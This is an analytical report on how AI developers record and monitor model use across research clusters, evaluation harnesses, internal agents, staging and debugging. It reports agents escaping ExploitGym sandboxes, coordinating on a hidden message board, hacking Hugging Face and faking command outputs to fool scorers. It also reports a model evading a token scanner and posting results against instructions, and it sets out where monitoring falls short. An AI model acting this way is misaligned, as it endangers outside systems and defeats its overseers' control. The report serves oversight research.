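The software in these experiments normally holds all the weights in memory. This lets the researcher attach a hook anywhere, but it also lets her code copy the weights. At RAND's third security level, which is meant to stop disgruntled employees and professional criminals, even authorised users may reach the weights only through an interface that makes copying difficult. RAND suggests three ways to do this and notes that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and interpretability research, use none of them because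 they give full access to the weights.

One option is to limit access to the weights to a set of narrow functions that the security team has reviewed. In RAND's example, customers could send text and receive tokens, while trusted researchers could run the model forward to its last layer and send gradients back through it. The functions have to be quite restrictive, because someone could call a function that returns one weight at a time until she had them all. RAND also warns that an engineer could easily extract the weights if she could run the model with any loss function she liked. This is a problem for interpretability, since inserting custom calculations is one of the forms of access that Bucknall and Trager list. The Jacobian lens also needs the middle layers, which RAND's example doesn't expose.

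Another option lets researchers run any code on a secure server but limits how much data can leave it. RAND's example limit is 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year, which is under 1% of the size of a trillion-weight model compressed to 4 bits per weight. This is very little for an interpretability researcher. In a model as wide as DeepSeek's R1-Zero, with 7,168 numbers per token at each layer, one layer's activations for a 1,000-token prompt take up about 14 megabytes at two bytes per number and would take 36 hours to export. Exporting a Jacobian lens for a single layer would take almost 11 days. The limit would be much less of a burden if researchers did their analysis on the server and exported only charts and summary figures.

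The remaining option is a room with an isolated network, where engineers can use the weights freely but can't bring in or take out electronic devices. Ordinary interpretability software could run there unchanged, though RAND expects this setup to be more expensive and harder to scale. The usual practice of running the software on a networked cluster, with no limit on what data can leave, is therefore a bigger obstacle than the software itself. Outside researchers can instead use services such as the National Deep Inference Facility, which runs their experiments on models it hosts.

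All three options are designed to prevent theft, and none by itself records what people ask the model. RAND partly addresses this with a separate rule that sufficiently capable models should have no other API where people can avoid the monitoring.

### Inside a research cluster

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) publicly describes some of the systems around such experiments. It covers the company's research clusters as of June 2024, when they ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

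Researchers first had to verify their identity through Microsoft's Entra ID, which also checked for unusual logins. To reach storage that held model weights, they applied through an internal service called AccessManager, and more than one person had to approve the request. Access expired after a set period unless they renewed it. OpenAI had connected GPT-4 to AccessManager to suggest the narrowest suitable role, because employees who can't find the right role tend to ask for one that is too broad.

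Kubernetes, an open-source system for running programs across many machines, started her jobs and restricted what they could do. The network allowed internet connections only to destinations on an approved list. Some riskier tasks ran inside gVisor, software that adds another barrier between a program and the machine.

The identity service can record when she logged in, AccessManager can record who approved her access, and Kubernetes can record which jobs she started. If the company has configured Kubernetes to keep an audit log, the log can also show that she opened a command line inside a running job, but not what she typed there. These records would not normally contain prompts or activations. An approval covers a period of time, so she could run thousands of experiments under one approval.

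OpenAI said that it had further controls for detecting problems but deliberately withheld the details. These controls may have included records of researchers' prompts. The company also said that research sometimes required exceptions to its rules, which it offset with other safeguards. It did not say how many exceptions there were, so its account describes how the clusters normally worked but not what every researcher could do.

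OpenAI has since added Control Room and extended its monitoring, but it is less clear how much these changes affect interpretability research. Control Room works through the company's inference engine. A program that loads the weights itself wouldn't need that engine, so it could run without Control Room's check unless OpenAI has built the same check into its research software. An experiment like the one with Soccer and Rugby also uses no tools, so the published monitoring requirements for tool use wouldn't cover it.

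### Frontier models and smaller ones

Much of the work on a research cluster uses models other than frontier models. Researchers often develop a method on a small model, where each run takes seconds, before they try it on a large one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a version of their tool on Gemma-3-27B, whose weights Google has published. The main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. They released the code and trained tools for several open models. Anyone with similar hardware can repeat that work, but doing so gives them no access to Claude.

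RAND excludes open-weight models from its standards because it sees no value in securing one copy of weights that anyone can download. The same reasoning applies to a toy model with a single layer, which can't do anything dangerous. Recording every run of these models in detail would add a lot of data but do little to improve oversight.

The dividing line is less obvious for a developer's own mid-sized models and for altered versions of them, such as the Haiku 3.5 with a hidden goal. These may be far less capable than frontier models and still behave in ways that no released model does. A researcher whose program takes the location of the weights as a setting can also switch from a small model to a frontier one by changing only that setting. The program and the account stay the same, so a job record is useful here only if it identifies the exact checkpoint that the program loaded.

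## How do evaluation harnesses run the model, and what do their records leave out?

An evaluation harness is a program that gives a model test tasks and scores the results. Most evaluations need only the model's text, so a harness can usually work through a logged service. Developers also run harnesses inside their research clusters, where they can test unreleased checkpoints. When they test for dangerous abilities, they often switch off the safeguards that apply to customers. OpenAI's case is the best documented because one of its evaluations went badly wrong in July 2026 and the company published a detailed account.

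### From task file to score

Suppose a team wants to know whether a model can exploit a flaw in some software. The task file contains instructions for the model, a description of the test machine, a time limit and a scoring rule. In many security tests, the test machine holds a secret string called a flag, and the model passes if it submits that string.

The harness reads the file and starts a sandbox with the target software. It sends the instructions to the model and then runs the model's commands one by one, as in a reinforcement learning rollout with tools, until the model submits an answer or reaches its limit. The sandbox contains only the model's tools, while the weights stay on the inference servers. A scorer then marks the answer, and the harness averages the marks over all N tasks:

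score = (1/N) Σ sᵢ

Here sᵢ is 1 if the model passes task i and 0 if it fails. ExploitGym, the cybersecurity benchmark in OpenAI's July tests, has 898 tasks. If a model attempted each one ten times and wrote 100 commands per attempt, the harness would send it about 900,000 requests, but most people might see only a single percentage as the result.

A task can fail because the model refused, the model lacked the skill, the sandbox crashed or the task was impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, so a model that solved all the others would have scored 78%.

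A pass can be misleading too. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that some agents worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. OpenAI's scorer checked only whether the flag was right, so METR believes these agents could have passed by submitting the flags they calculated.

An investigator needs the transcript to see how a model reached its answer. Open-source harnesses differ in whether they save one by default. EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, which many researchers use for question-and-answer tests, saves each prompt and answer only if the user turns on an option. Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), saves the full conversation unless the user turns this off. With either harness, the person who runs the test usually controls the folder where these files are saved.

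### Two ways to reach the model

A harness can send its requests to a logged endpoint, just as a customer's program would. The developer then has a second copy of every prompt and answer, and the person running the test can't edit that copy. If the harness's own transcript is missing or looks wrong, an investigator can check the request log.

The harness can also use inference servers inside the research cluster, or load the weights itself. In Inspect, switching from a hosted model to local weights may only require changing the model's name in the settings. The tasks and the transcript look much the same after the switch, but the transcript may be the only record of the text.

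Developers have ordinary reasons to run evaluations on the cluster. A checkpoint from the middle of a training run isn't on the production service, and a training program may start an evaluation automatically every few hours. Production software can also add instructions and filters that would change the result. Large evaluations would compete with customers for capacity. METR reports that OpenAI's ExploitGym experiments launched tens of thousands of agents across several models.

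According to OpenAI, each run of its research evaluations before the incident had its own sandbox, with network rules that varied by task. Some runs had no internet access, and others had limited browsing. Many could install software from a package server that OpenAI hosted internally. The network controls were meant partly to make a model's network activity visible and traceable to its source. However, many runs shared a credential for the package server, so an account name in that server's log wouldn't have shown which run made a request.

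As with a training job, someone can slip their own question into a task file, and a reviewer would find it only by comparing the saved prompts with the approved tasks. For an evaluation, the reviewer would also need to know which safeguards were off at the time.

### Why capability tests remove safeguards

Developers test for dangerous abilities partly to decide which safeguards a model needs. If the model refuses a task, the test reveals little about its skill. A criminal might get around the refusals, and a thief with the weights could train them away. Developers therefore test helpful-only versions, switch off filters, or do both.

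Evaluation harnesses may also let a model work for longer than customers can. OpenAI allowed some ExploitGym agents far more reasoning tokens than its products offer, to measure their maximum ability. Agents with larger token budgets were more likely to look for ways out of their sandboxes.

The two July models ran without OpenAI's production cyber safeguards, system prompts or auto-review. A system prompt is standing instructions that the developer puts before the user's text. In auto-review, a second model checks risky commands before they run. According to METR, neither model was a helpful-only version. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and OpenAI had turned off its cyber filters for the test. The other was a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and it ran about 95% of the agents in the attack.

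A job record that lists only "GPT-5.6 Sol" would not show whether the model had its usual protections. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this rate can fall more than a hundredfold with the production ChatGPT harness and system prompt. A useful evaluation record would need to include the checkpoint, system prompt, filters and harness version.

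Some capability tests require removing filters that block answers, but a monitor that only observes doesn't affect the score. OpenAI could have used its existing chain-of-thought monitors this way, but says they did not run on these evaluations.

### The signals before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents taking the ExploitGym tests escaped their sandboxes through a shared internal service, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. The breach lasted from 11 to 13 July. By then, OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for more than six weeks.

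During training runs in May, agents had begun leaving notes for one another on the package server. The table follows OpenAI's account of what its staff noticed.

| Date | Signal | Who saw it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent used the message board, and agents reached the internet against the rules | An internal team | The information didn't reach the leaders who later handled the July outage |
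| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning inside the research network | Security responders | They traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the message board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the package server's failure late the night before | Incident responders | They found that someone had taken administrator control, took the server offline and revoked credentials; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
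| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity by accounts linked to the package server | Incident responders | They began stopping the ExploitGym runs that day and connected them to Hugging Face on 20 July |

The alerts in June and July came from network monitoring, a server failure and account activity. None came from software reading the agents' transcripts, although the agents had often written down exactly what they were doing. OpenAI doesn't say how the internal team noticed the activity in late May.

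The responders on 27 June knew that agents were using the package server to communicate. Eight days later, according to OpenAI, the agents' message board and its significance were "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detection and response. They treated the incident as a server compromise and rebuilt the server. This wiped the message board, but agents created another one within days.

OpenAI's published timeline lists no internal alert during the breach. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. The alert on 19 July concerned a later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure. While investigating that attack, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the breach,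 which helped the companies realise they were investigating the same event.

The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began shutting down the agents' active runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads using the research model's family were shut down. Six days after that, OpenAI found and stopped another checkpoint from the same family, which had been receiving a small amount of traffic. The company apparently didn't have a complete list of where these models were running.

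OpenAI says in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a blog post from the same day that they should have. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta have since said that their own models also hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

### Would production safeguards have caught it?

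OpenAI concludes that its production guardrails would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. Its evidence comes from tests run after the incident and varies in strength.

The production cyber filters would have flagged the model's high-risk ExploitGym answers. But ExploitGym asks models to write exploits, so a filter could flag an agent that was doing what the test required, and this result doesn't show that the filter can distinguish an attack on the assigned target from an attack on Hugging Face. Auto-review is more relevant because it examines individual actions. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each attempt that OpenAI tested. OpenAI doesn't report how many harmless actions it would also have flagged, which matters if staff have to respond to every alarm.

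The most important claim for oversight is OpenAI's statement that its current chain-of-thought monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents were explicit in their reasoning. However, OpenAI used the incident to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour in its later reviews, and monitors improved using an incident should do better on it than on an unfamiliar one. METR didn't assess the safeguards because they were outside the agreed scope of its investigation, though it thought the cyber filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

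OpenAI aims to extend these monitors to all workloads in which a model has tools, and to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something concerning. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and if the responders can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. If OpenAI meets these targets, a serious case would take about an hour from detection to pause. OpenAI is also building a way to stop evaluations across the company by task or type of agent.

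Other parts of the plan don't depend on transcripts. OpenAI is setting a common baseline for monitoring accounts and networks in its research environments and adding sensors to the machines that host the sandboxes. Both measures could provide evidence of what an agent did even if its transcript was incomplete.

The published monitoring requirements don't cover interpretability experiments or tests in which the model has no tools, such as when a harness asks a helpful-only model a thousand questions about dangerous chemistry. A model without tools can't break into another company's systems during the test, so leaving these tests out makes sense if the requirements are meant to contain agents.

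### How complete were the transcripts?

OpenAI invited METR to study the agents' behaviour in late July. Two METR staff and the Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Their report is a rare outside test of whether a developer's records can show what its models did.

On the first visit, from 29 to 31 July, the investigators started with about 80 transcripts and a reconstructed set of about 150,000 message board entries. They asked for more, and OpenAI provided about 200 more transcripts and a full copy of the board with 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. The full copy arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, they wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions because they didn't know how complete the data was.

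The investigators learned on their second visit, on 5 and 6 August, that OpenAI had chosen these transcripts by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. This is a sensible way to find evidence quickly, but it tends to miss activity nobody knows to look for. To measure the gap, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they traced only three of those. OpenAI later traced six, then repeated the exercise with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

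The investigators had asked for broader data on 3 August. OpenAI replied that reconstructing the complete set would take substantial additional time, so the investigators continued with what they had. Most of the missing transcripts existed, since OpenAI produced them less than two weeks later, but it had no quick way to list every agent involved.

For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI used a much simpler search for any ExploitGym agent that had used the main message board. This produced 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. With the earlier set, the investigators had about 1,300. They repeated the test with 100 messages and found the exact action that wrote each of 93, a likely author for another six, and none for the last one.

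METR concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, and a little over 90% of the activity itself. The second figure is imprecise because it comes from a sample of 100, and finding 93 is consistent with a true share anywhere between about 86% and 97%. METR separately estimated that resets had erased 3–4% of the activity, which fits its result.

METR discovered only on its third visit, with the larger dataset, that agents had successfully faked the results of some of their own commands. An agent would appear to run one command while something else happened in the sandbox. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning suggested that they wanted to fool the automated scorer rather than people. METR couldn't rule out having missed subtler cases.

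OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. One possible explanation is that the logging system accurately copied false output from the sandbox. Such a transcript is a good record of what the model read and wrote, but weaker evidence of what happened on the machine. To establish that, an investigator would need a log from outside the sandbox.

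METR noted several other gaps:

- **Resets and early endings.** When a sandbox restarted, the agent lost its recent memory and the transcript lost the same stretch. One agent came across messages that it had written but couldn't remember sending. Other transcripts stopped before the agent's activity did.
- **Times.** The transcripts had approximate start and end times but none for individual actions. OpenAI said that it couldn't reconstruct them within the available time and computing. METR estimated them from moments when an agent had checked a clock. The median error in its tests was 12 seconds, but one estimate was off by about nine hours.
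- **Other channels.** Agents also communicated outside the main board. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of their unauthorised communication on the package server, and METR thought other services carried only a small share.
- **Late copying.** OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control to alter it. METR thought that changes were unlikely.

The three investigators also had far too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search it. They used about $400,000 of computing and received well over a thousand pages of analysis. The agents doing the analysis made errors that the investigators missed for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation, and METR acknowledged that it might not have noticed if the model had misled it.

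The investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all its data came from 7 July onwards. METR did not examine the training runs in May or the attack on OpenAI's infrastructure that led to the alert on 19 July, so the public has only OpenAI's account of those events.

### Outside evaluators

Developers also let other organisations test their models, sometimes before release. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes three levels of access. Google supported the project, which drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. The levels specify what an evaluator can see, and the way each kind of access works suggests where the records are probably kept.

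With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and sees the answers. It can run the harness and sandboxes on its own machines while the weights stay with the developer. The evaluator has its transcripts, and the developer can log the same requests, but only the evaluator can see everything that happened in the sandboxes.

Grey-box access may add token probabilities, the raw chain of thought, selected activations or the ability to fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning normally happens on the developer's systems and creates another version of the weights there. White-box access gives the evaluator the weights, activations, gradients and training data. If the evaluator works on the developer's premises, the developer can keep all the records. If the evaluator receives a copy of the weights, every run happens on the evaluator's machines, and the developer has to rely on the evaluator for a log.

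Evaluators often test versions of a model that customers never use. Evaluations before release typically use development checkpoints, and some are designed to measure what a model can do before the developer adds safeguards. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to give independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to unmitigated versions where appropriate. Hurel and colleagues point out that nobody has agreed what counts as sufficient, and that companies' policies vary widely. Some companies give outsiders almost no access to unreleased models.

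AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, by the same paper's count. Its Inspect software can run an agent's sandbox on the evaluator's machines and send requests to a model elsewhere. AISI would then have the full transcript and the developer would have the prompts and answers, though particular agreements may differ. AISI may not want a developer to keep its questions, because they could reveal sensitive knowledge about weapons or end up in the next model's training data. If the developer agreed not to log them, it would protect the test but lose its own record of how an outsider used a less restricted model.

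In METR's investigation at OpenAI, by contrast, the developer held the evidence. The investigators could request datasets but couldn't search OpenAI's systems. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report and limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. It also praises OpenAI's openness, but acknowledges that its own wish to keep companies cooperating influenced some judgement calls in drafting.

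The usual cyber filters interfered with METR's analysis of the attack, so OpenAI let the investigators use GPT-5.6 Sol without those filters and also gave them a version that METR calls "rail-free". OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model that led the attack, so the investigators could study what it had written but couldn't repeat any part of the test to see whether it would do the same again.

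## How is the model served to staff, staged for release and debugged?

Many of a developer's employees use its models all day. Their requests usually go to model servers like those behind the public gateway, but the models are often newer, with fewer safeguards and access to the company's own code. Engineers also run near-copies of the production service to rehearse a release, and sometimes send requests straight to a malfunctioning server. Developers have published a fair amount about how they monitor their staff's AI agents but very little about rehearsals and debugging, so the best guide to those is how web services and open-source cluster software normally work.

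### Assistants and agents for staff

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways an internally deployed system can differ from the public one: how the company configures it, who has access to it, and what they use it for. The report comes from Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI.

In Kwon and Casper's examples, an internal system may be able to read the company's private code, edit experimental code and launch training runs, none of which a customer's chatbot can do. Employees and other AI systems may both have access to it. The company may use it for work it would never give to an outsider's system, such as analysing detailed data about its users or designing the next model.

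Both papers rely mostly on public statements and plausible incentives, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge a significant information gap about how companies use their models. Developers have since confirmed some of the papers' account. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was also the one it used most internally, for coding, generating data and other work by agents. In August, the company disclosed Model 2, which is more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). If Anthropic keeps to its plan to use Model 2 only internally, the public gateway's log will never contain a request to it.

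Staff have also given these systems more power. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes it as routine for the systems to have enough access to take down an internal service, although the company would have rejected the idea a year earlier.

No frontier developer has published the full design of its internal service, but a session probably goes roughly as follows. An engineer asks a coding agent to find out why a data-processing job has slowed down. The agent's scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools, sends her question and some files to the internal service. The service checks who she is and passes the text to a model server. The model replies with a command, and the scaffold runs it and sends the output back to the model in a new request. After an hour, the scaffold may have sent 200 requests, each containing most of the conversation so far.

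The internal service can log all 200 under her name. The scaffold may keep its own transcript, and the code repository records any change the agent proposes. If the agent also launches a short training job to test its theory, that job runs a model on other machines, so the internal service's log shows the command that started the job but none of the model runs inside it. The job record probably carries the engineer's name, because the agent uses her account.

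### What developers log and monitor

Developers have said much more about the monitors that check the text of requests for problems than about how long they keep logs of that text or who can search those logs.

According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its monitor covered about 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The monitor had access to the full conversation, including the model's reasoning and the results of its commands, and reviews took about 30 minutes. Over five months, it led to around 1,000 moderate-severity escalations.

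These reviews took place after a session ended. Carlucci and colleagues point out that a coworker might already have approved the agent's code before the monitor's verdict arrived. The delay matters more when a session lasts for days, as OpenAI found with an internal model it had trained to work for very long periods.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal evaluation in which the company told the model to post its results only to Slack. The model was working on a public benchmark whose instructions were to post results to GitHub, so it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and posted them there. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a password-like token. The model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled it when needed. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so a monitor that judged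 one action at a time could miss the overall aim.

OpenAI paused access to the model and later restored it with a monitor that reads the whole session as it develops. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and may let the model continue. This design is sensible when the model has departed from its instructions. But if the instructions themselves are the problem, the employee who gave them also decides whether to dismiss the alert. OpenAI doesn't mention in its post whether anyone else receives the alert.

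To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran it again. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. The test was possible only because OpenAI had kept enough detail to rebuild those situations, although it notes that the reconstructions were imperfect. Anyone checking the result would also need transcripts of the new runs.

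Anthropic has published more detail about how much of its internal traffic it checks. The figures below come from its August 2026 risk report, as tabulated in the rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). "Extended thinking" is Anthropic's name for the chain of thought.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended thinking from common agent scaffolds | Output only | All |
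| Output with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Tool calls that could have an impact, from common coding scaffolds | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other internal API traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| All other traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A second stage then filters out false alarms, and researchers read about 50 sessions a week. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) described an earlier version of the system in which they read about 30 summaries a week. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the genuine alarms.

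The last row matters most to an investigator interested in people. When an employee asks a model a plain question and it uses no tools, the monitor reads about one in 5,000 such exchanges. The company reasons that a step without a tool call can't do any damage. thezvi objects that a model could use such steps to plan or to persuade the user. An employee's request for dangerous information would also fall into this row, since the answer is just text.

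Anthropic does not monitor some non-coding use but logs most of it, so an investigator could search those logs later if the company keeps them long enough. Some of this unmonitored use is apparently not logged. The same risk report discloses an instance of unmonitored and unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

A larger failure involved a setting that Anthropic had intended only for internal use. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the setting also applied to roughly 50,000 people with contractor access, who worked through outside vendors. It stopped the filters from blocking dangerous exchanges and from recording flagged ones or sending them for review. The raw transcripts survived, so Anthropic could later have Claude Sonnet 5 search them for suspicious exchanges.

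The risk report covers events up to mid-July 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, says that the company has since extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents, so the percentages in the table may understate what it checks now. The company is also building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

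Anthropic's longer-term goal is what it calls an "eyes on everything" state. As thezvi quotes the plan, Anthropic would gather and keep logs of all critical AI development activities and use AI to search them for concerning behaviour by insiders, including humans. thezvi thinks the company is not close to completing this plan and the others listed with it. The plan would still be a significant change, because the published monitoring is mostly for detecting misbehaviour by the model.

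Monitors also need maintenance. Carlucci and colleagues warn that when a company upgrades its internal model overnight, the monitor's alert thresholds may still be set for the old model. They found that the published frameworks don't specify who keeps access rules up to date or who has the authority to pause or restrict a model. They analyzed a generic company reconstructed from public documents, so developers may well have assigned these responsibilities internally without disclosing it.

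### What the law requires for internal use

The EU's AI Act applies when a company places an AI system on the market or puts it into service, which the Act defines to include supplying a system "for own use". Kwon and Casper take this to mean that deploying a system internally in the EU probably triggers obligations. The Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, but they argue that using AI to speed up commercial model development wouldn't qualify.

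The Act applies less directly to the general-purpose model inside such a system. Its duties for these models begin when the provider places the model on the market. Under one of its recitals, which explain how to read the law, a model should count as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The Act may therefore cover a company that connects its newest model to an internal coding agent, although nobody has tested these boundaries.

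Under the EU's code of practice, developers that sign it are asked to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release. They must update their reports when a model's capabilities change materially, for example when it gets access to more tools, but they decide which changes are material. Kwon and Casper also note that detailed reports on individual models are required only for models placed on the market, so for purely internal systems regulators would mainly see a high-level description of the company's procedures. If the recital applies to an internal agent, its model might need a detailed report, which is one more reason for regulators to clarify whether it does.

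California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. They must review their assessments when they decide to release a model or to use it "extensively internally". The law doesn't define "extensively", so it is unclear when experiments become use that requires a review.

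Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and must say whether the incident involved internal use. Employees who work on these risks get legal protection and an anonymous internal way to raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act is nearly identical on internal use, but it allows only 72 hours for ordinary incident reports and has no whistleblower protection. In both states, a developer must publish a report on a new model only when it makes the model available to a third party, so a model like Anthropic's Model 2 might never need one.

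thezvi reports that Anthropic reviewed Model 2 before using it internally and first deployed it in places with better controls. The review was much shorter than one before a public release, and internal reviews like this rely mostly or entirely on evidence from earlier checkpoints.

None of the duties that Kwon and Casper list requires a developer to log what its employees ask the model. A company could assess the risks of internal use every quarter and still be unable to find out what a particular employee had asked it. Having to report incidents gives a company some reason to keep records, since it can't explain an incident it can't reconstruct, but it files a report only after someone has noticed a problem.

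### Staging servers and canary releases

Before releasing a model, the team loads the new weights onto staging servers, connects them to a copy of the gateway and checks that the filters, limits and billing work. Web companies usually test changes to their services this way, and language models need the same testing because a fault can lie in the software around the weights.

Much of this work involves running the model when nobody needs its answers. In a load test, a program sends large numbers of requests to find out how many the servers can handle. An hour-long test at 200 requests per second runs the model 720,000 times. Starting a server can also run the model. vLLM, for example, processes dummy text at startup to measure how much memory it needs.

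A staging gateway can keep the same kind of request log as the production one, but companies often treat staging logs as disposable and delete them sooner. The requests may also be logged under a shared test account instead of a named engineer. An investigator could easily overlook an unusual question among 720,000 artificial ones, but should be able to find it with the script that generated the rest.

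Once the new version works well in staging, the team may begin a canary release. The gateway sends a small share of customer requests, perhaps 1%, to servers running the new version, and the team compares its errors and speed with those of the old version. If nothing goes wrong, the team raises the share in steps to 100%. Each is an ordinary request that produces one run and one log entry. The customer may not know that a different version answered, and neither will an investigator unless the log entry records the exact version as well as the model's public name.

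Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, shows why this detail matters. On 5 August 2025, the company began accidentally sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine change to how the company balanced traffic then raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. A log of model names alone would not have shown the error, because all these requests were for Sonnet 4.

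The company did use canary groups, along with benchmarks and spot checks, but they didn't reveal the full problem. A small canary can easily include a fault without anyone recognising it. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, the chance that a canary of n requests contains at least one example is:

P = 1 − (1 − 0.008)ⁿ

With 500 requests, this comes to about 98%. But a slightly worse answer doesn't trigger an error message, and a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so someone has to compare many answers to see that the new server is causing the problem.

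### Shadow deployment: one request, two runs

A shadow deployment lets engineers try a new model on real requests without showing customers its answers. Shadowing is common in web services, but frontier developers have published little about whether and how they use it. The following example therefore shows how it would work with standard tools.

Suppose the accounting firm from the first section sends another invoice. The gateway logs the request as usual, and the current model summarises the invoice. At the same time, the routing software sends a copy of the text to a server running the new model. The new model writes its own summary, but the firm receives only the current model's summary.

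| Record | Current model's run | New model's run |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway's request log | One entry, under the firm's account | None |
| Bill | The firm pays for the tokens | None |
| Model server's technical log | Time, length and any errors | Time, length and any errors |
| Saved answer | In the request log, if the developer keeps text there | Only if the shadow system saves it |

Envoy, an open-source program that many companies use to route traffic, can do this with a few lines of configuration. It returns the first answer without waiting for the second, and discards the second when it arrives. It normally adds "-shadow" to the address on the copied request so engineers can tell the two apart in their logs. To compare the answers, the team needs its own code to save them, or at least to score them.

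If a service gets 10 million requests a day and the team copies 1% of them to the new model, that model runs 100,000 times a day without adding an entry to the customers' log. The team can see this total in the shadow servers' statistics. To connect one of those runs to the customer whose text it used, an investigator needs an identifier that appears in both the customers' log and the shadow servers' records.

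Shadowing works less well for conversations than for single requests. When the firm asks a follow-up question, its program sends back the conversation so far, including the current model's first summary, so the new model has to continue from an answer it didn't write. Shadowing works even less well for agents, because nobody should run the new model's commands when the customer never agreed to have two models working on the same files. It can therefore show the first command an agent would choose but not the result of a day's work, which may be one reason developers learn so much about long tasks from their own staff's use.

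A team can also save real prompts and run them through the new model later, a method called replay. This doesn't require a second server to keep up with live traffic. Both methods make another copy of the customer's text. If the contract bars the developer from keeping that text, the shadow system can't keep it either, and the only lasting record of the second run may be its length and a score.

### Debugging sessions

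When a model service gives bad answers, the fault could be in the gateway, a filter, the routing, the model server, the chip or the weights. An engineer can narrow this down by sending the same prompt directly to one server and then to another. The gateway would make this comparison harder, because it might add instructions, choose a different server each time or hide the raw output. The engineer may also want the token probabilities, which can show errors that aren't visible in the finished text.

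Anthropic's 2025 postmortem describes two faults of this kind. A configuration error occasionally made the model write Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions. A fault in a compiler, the software that turns a program into instructions for a chip, sometimes dropped the most probable token when the model was choosing its next word. The compiler fault was inconsistent and could change depending on whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

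Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the investigation. They limited when engineers could read customers' conversations, especially ones that customers hadn't reported, so the engineers often couldn't see the faulty answers. The rules protect customers, but they also give engineers more reason to write their own test prompts, and those runs may leave no entry in the customers' log. The postmortem doesn't describe what records Anthropic kept of its engineers' tests.

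On a Kubernetes cluster, an engineer can open a command line inside the program that runs the model server, or connect temporarily to the server from her own machine. Either way, the audit log, if the company keeps one, records her account, the time and the name of the program she connected to.

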